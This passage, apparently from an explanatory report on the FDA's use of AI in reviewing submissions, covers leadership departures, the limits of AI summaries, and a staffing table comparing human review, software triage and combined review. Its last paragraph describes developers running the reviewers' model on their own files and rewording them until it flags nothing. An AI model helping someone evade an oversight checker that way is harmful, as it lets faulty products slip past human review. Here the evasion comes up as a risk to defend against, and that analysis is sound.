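The people who championed the project have also left. Commissioner Martin Makary, the chief artificial intelligence officer and the acting chief information officer all stepped down in 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. The agency has also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

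Summarizing is a sensible first use for a software assistant, because a reviewer can check a summary against its source. It is also where a hurried reviewer is most at risk of being misled, because an assistant that condenses the company's own summary adds another layer between the reviewer and the data. The assistant would help more if the reviewer used it to search the data directly, for example to find every patient who stopped treatment after fainting.

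### What software does to the number of reviewers

Software can reduce the number of reviewers needed by selecting a smaller set of files for people to read. It can also read every file alongside them, which leaves the number of reviewers almost unchanged but should catch more problems. Which approach is better depends on the software's detection rate.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 files have a serious problem that is visible in the file, and reviewers find 60 percent of those problems in 200 hours per file. Suppose the software also raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the other 900 files, and that reviewers recognise a real problem once the software flags it. Checking a flag takes ten hours for someone already reading the whole file.

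| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Problems caught if the software finds 80% | Problems caught if the software finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every file, no software | 192 | 60 | 60 |
| People read only the files the software flags | 38 to 50 | 80 | 20 |
| People read every file and check every flag | 195 | 92 | 68 |

With good software, reading only the flagged files would catch a third more problems with a quarter of the staff. With poor software, this approach would fail badly, and nobody would notice for years because the systems in the missed files would go to market without human review. Having people read every file and also check the software's flags does better than people alone in both cases, but it saves no staff, and the gain would shrink if people and software overlook the same problems.

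Nobody has measured where real software falls between 20 and 80 percent on real files. Its rate would probably also drop once developers knew which model the reviewers used, because they could run the same model on their own files and rewrite the text until it flagged nothing. Honest developers would fix the faults it found, which is a real benefit, but dishonest ones would change only the wording, a kind of gaming that Marino and colleagues list among the risks. This is much harder when the software checks test logs or the system itself, because the developer then has to change the results and not just the description of them.
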